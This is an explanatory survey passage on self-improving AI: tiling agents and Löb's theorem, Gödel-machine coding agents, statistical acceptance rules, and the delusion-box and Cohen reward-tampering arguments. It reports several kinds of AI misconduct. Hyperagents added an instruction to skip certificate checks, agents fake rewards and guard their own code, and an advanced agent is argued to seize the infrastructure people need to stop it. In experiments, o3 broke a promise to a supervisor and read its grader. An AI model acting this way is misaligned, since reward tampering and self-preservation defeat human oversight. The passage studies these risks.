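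Parametric polymorphism, also from the 2013 draft, lets the agent keep one system. The system contains a symbol κ (kappa) for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom that lowers it by one:

$$\kappa>0\;\Rightarrow\;\big(\Box A(\kappa)\to A(\kappa-1)\big)$$

Before it acts, the agent must prove that nothing unsafe will happen in the next κ steps. Its successor will prove the same thing one step later. The axiom lets the agent rely on its successor's proof for only κ − 1 steps, but the agent's own step brings the total to κ. Because κ could be any number, the agent is safe for as long as it runs, although it can't prove this itself.

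In the button example, the agent's proof would have to work even when κ is 0. The axiom provides no trust in that case, so the agent can't wait for its successor and has to press the button.

The drawback is that the agent can trust an identical agent about later decisions, but not about the present one. Suppose it faces a hard choice and sees a copy of itself, in the same situation, take a certain action. It knows that the copy acts only on proofs, but it can rely on the copy's proof for only κ − 1 steps, one fewer than it needs, so it has to repeat the whole calculation. A commenter on *Vingean Reflection* thought this was right, because agents that imitate one another might all act without any of them having checked the reasoning. The post now specifies that the copy made its decision independently.

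| Remedy | Number of rewrites | Does the button get pressed? | Trust in an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker system each time | Limited | Yes | None |
| Marcello's Waterfall | Unlimited | No | None |
| Vouching only for checkable statements | Unlimited | Yes | None |
| Parametric polymorphism | Unlimited | Yes | Later decisions only |

### Acting on the existence of a proof

An agent may be unable to trust its own notes. Suppose it proves a theorem, writes it in a notebook because its memory is full, and reads it later. It can conclude that it must have proved the theorem, but Löb's theorem prevents it from concluding that the theorem is true. *Vingean Reflection* reports a suggestion by Nik Weaver that the agent should act on "there is a proof of $A$" just as it would act on $A$, and likewise on "there is a proof that there is a proof of $A$". The agent doesn't add $A$ to its theorems,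 so no contradiction follows. This solves the notebook problem but not the original obstacle, because an agent observing a copy of itself can't tell how many layers of "there is a proof" lie behind the copy's action.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests that the successor should only think, while the first agent keeps the power to act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The restriction makes the problem easier, but the part that decides what to do with the successor's conclusions stays unchanged.

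James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (May 2025) returns to the idea of relying on future proofs. The paper shows that a simple kind of tiling works if a program proves that safety proofs will exist, instead of proving safety directly. In the argument about the child, this means stopping after the first step. Payor expects the method to be brittle. It also leaves the second step to the designers, since only their belief in the system connects "provably safe" with "safe".

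### Replacing certainty with probability

Löb's theorem is about proof, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a way for an agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. They required that for any statement $A$ and any numbers $a$ and $b$,

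$$a<P(A)<b\;\Rightarrow\;P\big(a<P(A)<b\big)=1$$

The agent then knows each of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. Let $L$ be the statement "the agent gives $L$ a probability below 1/2". If the probability were below 1/2, the agent would be certain of that, and so of $L$. If it were above 1/2, the agent would be certain that $L$ was false. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 1/2. The agent is sure that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but undecided about whether it is below 0.5. Reflective oracles avoid contradiction in much the same way.

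Using probabilities is not enough to avoid the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that this system has the problem in almost the same form as proof-based systems. The system is also too demanding to run on a computer.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, is at least computable. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates. One can think of the probabilities as prices in a market where simple, fast programs buy and sell bets on the statements. The procedure sets prices so that no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Among the results that Garrabrant and colleagues prove is a form of self-trust, which is roughly

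$$P_n\big(A\mid P_m(A)>p\big)\;\gtrsim\;p\qquad\text{for } m>n$$

Here $P_n$ stands for the procedure's beliefs after $n$ rounds of calculation. Suppose the procedure now gives a 50% chance that a certain huge number is prime. If it learned only that it would put the chance above 90% after many more rounds, it should raise its estimate to about 90% now. If it regularly set this conditional estimate too low, a trader could profit by buying bets now and selling them later.

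This is close to what Vingean reflection requires, since the present version relies on the later one's conclusions without knowing how it will reach them. But the theorem holds only in the limit as the number of rounds grows, and it gives no round by which the trust becomes reliable. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport point out in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that such a procedure's early beliefs can be almost anything. The theorem also concerns the same procedure's beliefs after more calculation, not the actions of a new program. In November 2024, Abram Demski wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that only a limited tiling result existed for decision-making based on logical induction.

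### Tiling without proofs

Demski and colleagues study tiling for agents that maximise expected utility. They say that an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version. Ordinary decision theories fail this test even when the agent can calculate everything. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. It asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads, and pays the agent $100 if it lands tails, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. An agent that considers only what can still happen will refuse to pay after seeing heads. Knowing this, it would want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it will pay.

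Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this conflict. It chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. One version chooses a complete policy in a single calculation, and Demski and colleagues easily prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent has already worked out what every later version will do, so the result does not apply to trusting a smarter successor.

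Another version chooses each action separately, without knowing what it will choose in other situations. This is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a green or red button twice, without remembering its first choice. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press green the other time with probability $g$, green is worth $10g$ and red is worth $5(1-g)$, so it presses red when $g$ is below 1/3. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself.

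Demski and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, this second kind of agent doesn't strictly prefer any self-modification. The agent needs to know only which rule it will follow later, not what the rule will choose, but one assumption requires its estimate of the result to be at least as high as if it knew the choice. They compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Another assumption limits each self-modification to changing the response to a single observation. They describe their theorems as preliminary sketches.

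*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the agent's estimates to contain errors. The agent may then value modifying itself more than its other options, but by at most the sum of those errors. Under further conditions on how the agent learns, this excess averages to zero over time. One way of meeting those conditions requires the agent to explore its environment, which could be dangerous for a physical machine.

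All these theorems describe when an agent has no incentive to change itself, but a self-improving agent has to want some changes and still reject those that would make it untrustworthy. Demski and colleagues assume that utility depends on the agent's outward behaviour and not on how it thinks, because an environment could otherwise punish a stable design for no good reason. Under that assumption, an agent gains nothing by switching to a faster program that makes the same choices, and the same is true of reflective AIXI.

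### Relying on evidence

An obvious objection is that nobody builds agents that wait for proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* observed in 2014 that AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning rather than logic. Mathematicians trust ZFC without a proof that it is consistent, and an agent could do the same by assigning a 99.9% probability to ZFC's consistency. Löb's theorem allows this confidence because it only rules out a proof from within the system. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which defends this research, grants that by default the Löbian obstacle would not have stopped anyone able to build a safe self-improving AI. Its main reason for studying the problem is that the problem is precise enough to show whether a proposed solution works.

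The reply is right that the obstacle need not stop a physical agent from improving itself. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect agents to use it when they need very high confidence about the code of a later version. The procrastination paradox does not depend on proofs, so an agent that trusts its successors based on evidence could still leave a task to them forever.

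Such an agent can no longer rely on a single argument, made before the first rewrite, to cover every later one. It has to gather new evidence for each version, and small risks add up. If each rewrite has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of making 1,000 rewrites without a harmful one is only about 37%. Raising that to 99% would require a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per rewrite.

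The evidence can also go out of date when the agent changes the method that produces or judges its successors. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that can modify both an agent and the procedure for improving it. When some tasks in a tampered benchmark used websites with self-signed security certificates, the system added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on a clean benchmark. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that an agent's true performance can decline even if its goals stay the same, because the measured score differs from the real objective.

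A proof requirement would have stopped the Hyperagents failure only if someone had listed certificate checks as something to preserve. When designers can state such a requirement exactly, they can put the code that enforces it out of the agent's reach and prove that no permitted rewrite can alter or bypass it, without needing a general theorem about the successor's reasoning. The rest of the program can then change based on evidence, but this protects only the requirements the designers thought to write down.

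## Accepting changes by testing them

An agent can test a successor instead of looking for a proof. It runs its current version and the successor on the same tasks and compares the results, as engineers do with a new version of a program. Researchers have built several agents that do this. But a test only measures how the successor performed on the tested tasks, and that successor may become the ancestor of hundreds of later versions.

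### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known example is the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which is built from agents that write and repair software. Each agent is a language model with a scaffold, the ordinary program that gives the model its instructions and tools. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. Since the scaffold is software, improving it is a coding task. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself.

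The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only the original. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the most promising agents get 200 in total.
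5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the original. It had learned to view files by line, replace single passages, and make several attempts at a problem before choosing the best.

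This acceptance rule is lenient, because a low score makes an agent less likely to become a parent but doesn't exclude it. The leniency was useful because twice in the best agent's line of descent, a child scored lower than its parent, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended the line. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a score of only 39.7% for a greedy version of the search, which always builds on the best agent so far. In another comparison, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon levelled off.

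The system could not change its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model to future work because one run already took about two weeks.

The improvements carried over to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original scaffold solved 19% of the tasks and the best one 59.5%. But the test scores exaggerated some of the progress. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky agents, which probably explains part of the difference.

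### Successors with higher scores

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants perform instead of by their own scores. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports that it reached 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. In August 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, gave agents more to learn from before each edit. An agent could compare its attempts at two different tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. Liu and colleagues ran both systems with the same open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the same number of tests:

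| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after a search on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after a search on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The last two rows show how well the improvements carried over to benchmarks that the search did not use. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's large gain on Polyglot almost disappeared on these benchmarks, while the Mendel Gödel Machine still showed a smaller one.

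Even the starting agent in the first row scored higher than the best agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine. This rough comparison suggests that better language models account for much of the progress since 2025. None of these systems improves its own model. The scores of the two machines in that row differ by only three tasks out of 60, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited their number of independent runs.

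*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) made a more careful comparison and found smaller gains. It ran each method twelve times with equal amounts of testing and scored the results on tasks the search had never used. The paper's own method, which predicts from the text of an edit whether it is worth testing, improved on the starting agent by 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. On short programming problems with GPT-4o, it scored 87.0%, compared with 85.1% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents and 81.2% for the starting agent. The 95% confidence interval for its lead over the Huxley-Gödel method ran from −0.9 to 4.7 points, so the two may be equally good.

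*Hyperagents* (2026) introduces the system that learned to skip certificate checks in the experiment described earlier. The system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond coding. It can also edit its own improvement procedure, which brings it closer to recursive self-improvement.

### An error budget for every update

Small differences between scores can easily be due to chance. A gain of two percentage points on 200 tasks is four tasks. Even if a new agent solves four tasks that the old one failed and fails none that the old one solved, chance alone would produce a result that favourable one time in 16. A stricter test helps, but if the agent repeats it often enough, a useless change will probably pass. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%.

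Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, solve this by setting one error budget, δ, for the agent's whole life. The $k$th candidate to reach the final test has to meet a standard that a useless or harmful change would pass with a probability of at most

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}=\delta\Big(\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}\Big)$$

When we add these up, all the terms cancel except the first and the last, so the total never exceeds δ. The chance that at least one bad change passes is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it is also at most δ, however many changes the agent tries and even if each proposal depends on what happened to the earlier ones.

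The agent must fix each candidate before it draws new test data, and a failed attempt also uses up its share of the budget. The table below shows the budget for δ = 5%. Its last column gives a number of comparisons that is enough for one simple test to detect a true gain of two percentage points nine times out of ten.

| Attempt | Error allowed | Budget used so far | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
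| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 59,000 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% | 69,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% | 92,000 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.95% | 126,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 4.995% | 158,000 |

The standard becomes 500,000 times stricter between the first attempt and the thousandth, but the number of comparisons needed less than triples. The size of the improvement matters much more, since detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many comparisons. More efficient tests can require far fewer comparisons.

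Wu and colleagues tested the method on a small problem whose answers they knew exactly, choosing how finely to divide an interval when estimating the integrals of 36 functions. In each of 2,000 runs, the program considered 40 changes. All the rules below except the last began by comparing the old and new settings on eight sampled functions:

| Acceptance rule | Runs that accepted a bad change | Integrals accurate enough at the end | Comparisons per run |
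|---|---|---|---|
| Eight comparisons only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Second test, 5% error each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Second test, shared error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The second test prevented the errors, and the shared budget added nothing in this case. The program also made nine times as many comparisons for a gain of less than two points. In simulations with noisier results, the budget reduced the share of runs with a bad change from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the changes the budget blocked were useless rather than harmful, and the program missed more good ones, so it ended with lower scores than under the 5% rule.

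Wu and colleagues also used the method to train an image classifier. After initial training, the system tried three learning rates, which control how much the network changes at each step. The best candidate beat the current network by 11.9 points in 25,000 comparisons, so the system adopted it. In the second round, the best candidate led by 0.4 points on the development images but only tied the current network in the final test, so the system rejected it. A separate set of images confirmed that the rejected network was better by only 0.04 points. The experiment shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but two decisions are too few to tell us much about its error rate over a long life.

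The guarantee concerns whether a change improves a stated score, so it does not limit how harmful a rare mistake could be. It also holds only if the agent cannot alter the test, the test data or the record of the budget. Wu and colleagues prove that if there is a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from a single test can be, the expected number of accepted changes is finite. To keep improving forever under such a budget, an agent must therefore be able to gather stronger and stronger evidence.

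### A candidate that is good only if rejected

An ideal acceptance rule would accept every improvement and nothing else. *The Self-Improvement Problem*, by Brian Moser and colleagues, proves that no program that always reaches a decision can do this. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Let $V$ be any rule that compares the current agent $p$ with a candidate $q$ and always answers "accept" or "reject".

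Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Let $q$ be a program that runs $V$ on $p$ and $q$, then outputs 0 if $V$ accepts $q$ and 1 if $V$ rejects it. Such a $q$ exists because a program can contain its own description, and $q$ always finishes because $V$ does.

| Decision of $V$ | Output and score of $q$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | $V$ has accepted a candidate that is no better than $p$ |
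| Reject | 1 | $V$ has rejected an improvement |

The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some programs score higher than others. The candidate imitates a low-scoring program if $V$ accepts the candidate and a high-scoring one if $V$ rejects it.

Random decisions don't avoid the problem. Suppose a rule tosses coins, always finishes, and gives the right answer at least two thirds of the time for every candidate. Another program could work through every possible series of coin tosses and take the likelier answer. That program would always be right, which the proof rules out. Keeping the rule secret would make $q$ harder to write, but $q$ would still exist, and an agent might learn to predict the rule's decisions from past ones.

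Searching a list of proposals for any one improvement can also fail. The list could consist of copies of $p$ and a single candidate that outputs 0 if the search selects it and 1 if it doesn't. The search would then fail whatever it returned. A computer has checked the proofs for both the acceptance rule and the search.

A rule can meet half of the ideal by rejecting every change, which avoids all the bad ones, or by accepting every change, which includes all the good ones. The original Gödel machine accepts only changes it can prove are improvements, so it misses infinitely many others. The statistical version also misses improvements, and it allows a small chance of error. The theorem does not apply to a rule that consults a person, because such a rule is not a program, but the person could still judge wrongly.

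The candidate in the proof is artificial, and an ordinary search is unlikely to find it. The result matters more when the system that proposes changes can predict the test, because it can then find changes that do well on the test without being improvements. No automatic rule can exclude all of these changes and still accept every real improvement.

### What time limits restore

In practice, tests have time limits, which rule out this kind of candidate. Suppose the score counts only what a program outputs within $T$ steps, and the agent considers a limited number of proposals. A rule can then run each proposal for $T$ steps and accept exactly those that score higher than the current agent. The candidate would have to run this procedure inside itself, which takes more than $T$ steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0, and the rule correctly rejects it.

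The guarantee applies only to the score with the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of agents in which every change raises that score and lowers the true one. With six tasks, it looks like this:

| Agent | Right within the limit | Right but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After one change | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
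| After two changes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After three changes | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each change makes one slow answer fast and another slow answer wrong. The test gave slow answers no credit, so it can't detect when one becomes wrong. The same construction works for any even number of tasks, and the true score always ends up halved. None of the agents is trying to deceive the test. An error budget would not help, because the measured score really rises with each change.

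Occasional tests with a much longer time limit would reveal the decline. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score could fall if the source of proposals adapted to the schedule of those longer tests. Anything else a test leaves out, such as security or how easily people can understand the code, can also decline, and a longer time limit would not reveal that.

### Changes that weaken later learning

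A change can also raise an agent's present score while making it less able to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this the utility–learning tension. In their example, a program sorts points on a line into two groups by the sign of a polynomial at each point, and it may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score.

A polynomial of degree $d$ can divide any $d+1$ points into two groups in every possible way. With 100 examples, degree 99 is therefore enough for a perfect score, even if someone assigned the groups by tossing coins, so a perfect score is no evidence that the program will classify the next point correctly. If a person later corrects three of the examples, the program can change the curve to fit those three points and still misjudge similar ones.

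The capacity of a set of rules, or its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, is the largest number of points the rules can sort in every possible way. Given enough examples, an ordinary learner with finite capacity is guaranteed to come close to the best rule in its set, whatever process generates the data. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if the combined set of all the rules it could ever reach has finite capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough, because the combined set can still have unlimited capacity.

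One proposal sets two conditions for accepting a change. The new version must make fewer errors on separate validation data, by a margin large enough to rule out chance, and its rules must belong to a set with limited capacity that the designers chose in advance. With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least a chosen amount τ. This also limits the number of changes. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30%, the best rule in the set has an error rate of 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can accept at most ten changes.

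An agent that could edit the capacity limit would have a reason to remove it, since the limit blocks changes that would raise the agent's score. Wang and colleagues therefore require either that the agent be unable to edit the limit or that every change to the limit preserve the same guarantee. They don't claim to have fully solved the problem of protecting the limit.

The theorem describes the worst case, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well despite their enormous capacity. An agent that exceeds the limit loses the guarantee but may still learn. The theorem also assumes that the data come from a fixed source, which is rarely true for an agent that acts on the world.

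In a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) describe a learner that receives both task rewards and human corrections. The learner may gradually give the corrections less weight while it continues to improve at its tasks. Every step would then pass a test of present performance, even though the same amount of correction changes the learner's behaviour less and less.

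The experiment by Wang and colleagues offers only weak support. They trained one classifier for a limited time and another for much longer. The two were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The same corrective training then improved the first classifier's accuracy on new examples by 0.50 percentage points and the second's by 0.44. Both gains had a reported uncertainty of more than 0.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues call the study a toy example. They suggest training every candidate on a fixed set of corrections before accepting it, and rejecting those that no longer learn enough from them.

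### How closed the loop is now

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors automate only part of the work of building a better agent, because people still choose the benchmark and supply a trained model. Coding is a favourable case because a computer can run a program's tests quickly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which goes further by extending its own scaffold while working on a task instead of in a separate search.

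AI development as a whole also forms a loop. Genewein and colleagues argue that weak recursive improvement, with people involved, is probably already under way. AI systems help write research code, plan experiments and design chips, and they find better algorithms and network designs. They also produce data that can train their successors, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go from its own games. Groups of AI systems could also improve by specialising and using the resources they save to expand, but so far they gain more from working in parallel than from true specialisation.

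It is unclear how fast a fully closed loop would run. Research tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They don't expect this alone to stop AI research, because a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year of growth in computing power and efficiency. Those researchers would still have to wait for large training runs, physical experiments and new chip factories.

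Genewein and colleagues consider evaluation one of the most plausible practical barriers. A loop that improves quickly needs tests that improve as quickly, and AI systems already exhaust new benchmarks faster and faster. Under strong pressure to score well, groups of agents have found behaviours that automatic tests were not designed to detect. Once systems surpass people, comparison with human answers no longer works. AI could help write harder tests, but nobody knows how to make a practical set that both measures general ability and ensures safety. Developers could instead judge a system by its contribution to an open-ended goal such as scientific progress, which is harder to exhaust. But results would arrive rarely, so an agent might wait a long time to learn whether a change to itself had helped.

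## Whether AIXI's goal is the reward signal or something in the world

A self-improving agent keeps the changes that appear to serve its goal, whatever rule it uses to accept them. AIXI's goal is to maximise the sum of the numbers it receives as rewards. In a physical agent, those numbers pass through a wire, a memory cell or a file, and an agent that can rewrite its own program can probably access these too. Its builders want the work that the numbers are meant to represent. If the agent changed the numbers directly, it might do none of that work, even if its goal stayed the same through many rewrites.

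### The delusion box

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, as the wiki entry *Delusion Box* recalls. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, built a model of the problem. They placed a programmable box between the world and the agent's senses. Each action now has two parts, one that acts on the world and one that is a program $d_t$ for the box:

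$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here $o^e_t$ is the observation that the world sends and $o_t$ is the one that the agent receives. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan in the same way but value different things:

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation | Sets the reward to 1 and leaves the rest of the observation alone |
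| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a goal achieved, the sooner the better | Produces those observations itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Replaces the world with a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible | Avoids using it constantly |

The reward-seeking agent can start using the box before it is certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward per cycle it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least $P$ per cycle, and not using it gives at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$. This threshold is 67% if $\bar r$ is 0.5 and 91% if $\bar r$ is 0.9.

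The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence. Its utility halves with each step of delay, so if the box could produce the right observations in 3 steps and the real task takes 10, the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$ (about 0.8%).

The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box because it learns nothing from a sequence that it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau argue this informally for an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. But the agent avoids the box only because it has no task that the box could fake, so it would clean an office only if cleaning were the most informative experiment available.

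Requiring proofs doesn't stop an agent from using the box. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would also use it, because doing so raises the expected reward, which is what the machine's proofs are about.

They then let the environment overwrite the agent's program. In their simplest case, the program either stays as it is or becomes a "simpleton" that sets the reward to 0 from then on. The original program sets the reward to 1, so the agent's total reward equals the number of cycles its code survives. The best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, and it watches the world only for threats to that code.

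### Six premises about the reward channel

Ring and Orseau assume the agent has already explored enough to suspect that there is a box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would look for one. Cohen restates their six premises in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

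Suppose a robot tidies an office, and a supervisor rates its work by pressing a button that stores a number in the robot's memory. Two hypotheses fit everything the robot has experienced. On the task hypothesis, reward depends on how tidy the office is. On the channel hypothesis, reward depends on the number in memory, however that number got there.

| Premise | Role in the argument | An agent that escapes it |
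|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its world at least as well as people do | It thinks of the channel hypothesis | One that never needs to work out where reward comes from |
| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | It considers a test | One designed to be pessimistic, or kept close to imitating people |
| 3. It has no large bias against the channel hypothesis | It takes the hypothesis seriously | One that has only ever seen chess boards |
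| 4. A test is possible and cheap | It runs the test | One that plans only a short way ahead, or has stopped learning |
| 5. If nobody can show that a feat is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | It finds a way to control the channel | One sealed in with its operator for each episode |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats weaker ones if winning is possible | People fail to stop it | One that is not much more capable than people |

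The robot can test the two hypotheses by making them disagree, for example by changing the number while the office is untidy. The test would confirm the channel hypothesis, because the robot's program reads the number in memory. From then on, anyone who might restore the old arrangement would threaten the robot's future reward. Cohen concludes that such an agent, planning over the long term, would take control of the infrastructure people need to stop it, and that everyone would die.

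AIXI's own weights show how much depends on premises 3 and 4. Suppose tidying earns 0.9 per cycle on either hypothesis. Setting the number directly earns 0 on the task hypothesis and 1 on the channel hypothesis. If the channel hypothesis takes 5 more bits to describe, its weight is 32 times smaller, and AIXI runs the test only if it has more than 288 cycles left. If the difference is 20 bits, it needs more than 9.4 million, which at ten cycles a second is about 11 days. A bias against the channel hypothesis therefore delays the test, but an agent with a long enough horizon runs it anyway. (The calculation leaves out the risk of getting caught.)

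Using figures he deliberately biased towards optimism, Cohen estimates a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent run by people who aren't trying to avoid the six premises would happen to violate at least one of them. This is a personal judgement, and readers who expect companies to prefer agents with short horizons will put the chance higher.

### Whether trained models follow the grader

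Critics of Cohen's argument object that training with rewards need not produce an agent that tries to get reward. For example, a chess program can collect reward at a superhuman rate while aiming only to win at chess. Cohen replies with the example of a program that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to find out what produces the score in each game and then pursue that. He expects an agent that has learned this strategy to try it elsewhere.

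In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this tendency in language models. Observation alone can't reveal it, because when the grader (the automated process that scores a model's answers) rewards what the developers intended, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the developers' intentions. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader.

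1. They generated thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe what the grader and the leadership prefer but never how an AI responds, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
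3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

Each set has to cover both parties. In early trials that described only one party's preferences, the models inferred that the other party wanted the same thing.

The method first had to work on models with a known answer. Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and the method mostly identified the right one, though less reliably for the model trained to please users. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then can finish the job only by using it:

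| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often with the first belief as it did before seeing any documents. Believing that the grader rewards honesty changed that rate much more, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished at any cost.

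The trend also appeared in choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less. Training that rewarded cheating on tests had a similar effect. On one style choice, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

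This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to track what its grader rewards, which supports the first steps of Cohen's argument. But it comes from a single o3 training run and mostly from short tasks. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. The experiments didn't test whether a model would take control of its reward. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, versions of o3 from the same run looked for the grading program and read it in up to a third of the samples, but reading a grader is a much smaller step than taking control of it.

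### Reward as evidence of what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017) rejects the starting point of Cohen's argument. In conference slides, he calls the mathematical framework of reinforcement learning wrong because it treats the reward signal as the actual reward. He argues that the signal is a human action that carries information about the true reward, so an agent that hijacks it only loses information.

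For example, suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want the books sorted by author or by subject, and it will sort a new delivery on each of ten days. If it tries one method and waits to see whether the owner presses the approval button, it will get 9.5 days right on average. If it presses the button itself, it learns nothing and will get only 5 right on average, so an agent that wants to do what the owner wants has a reason to protect the button.

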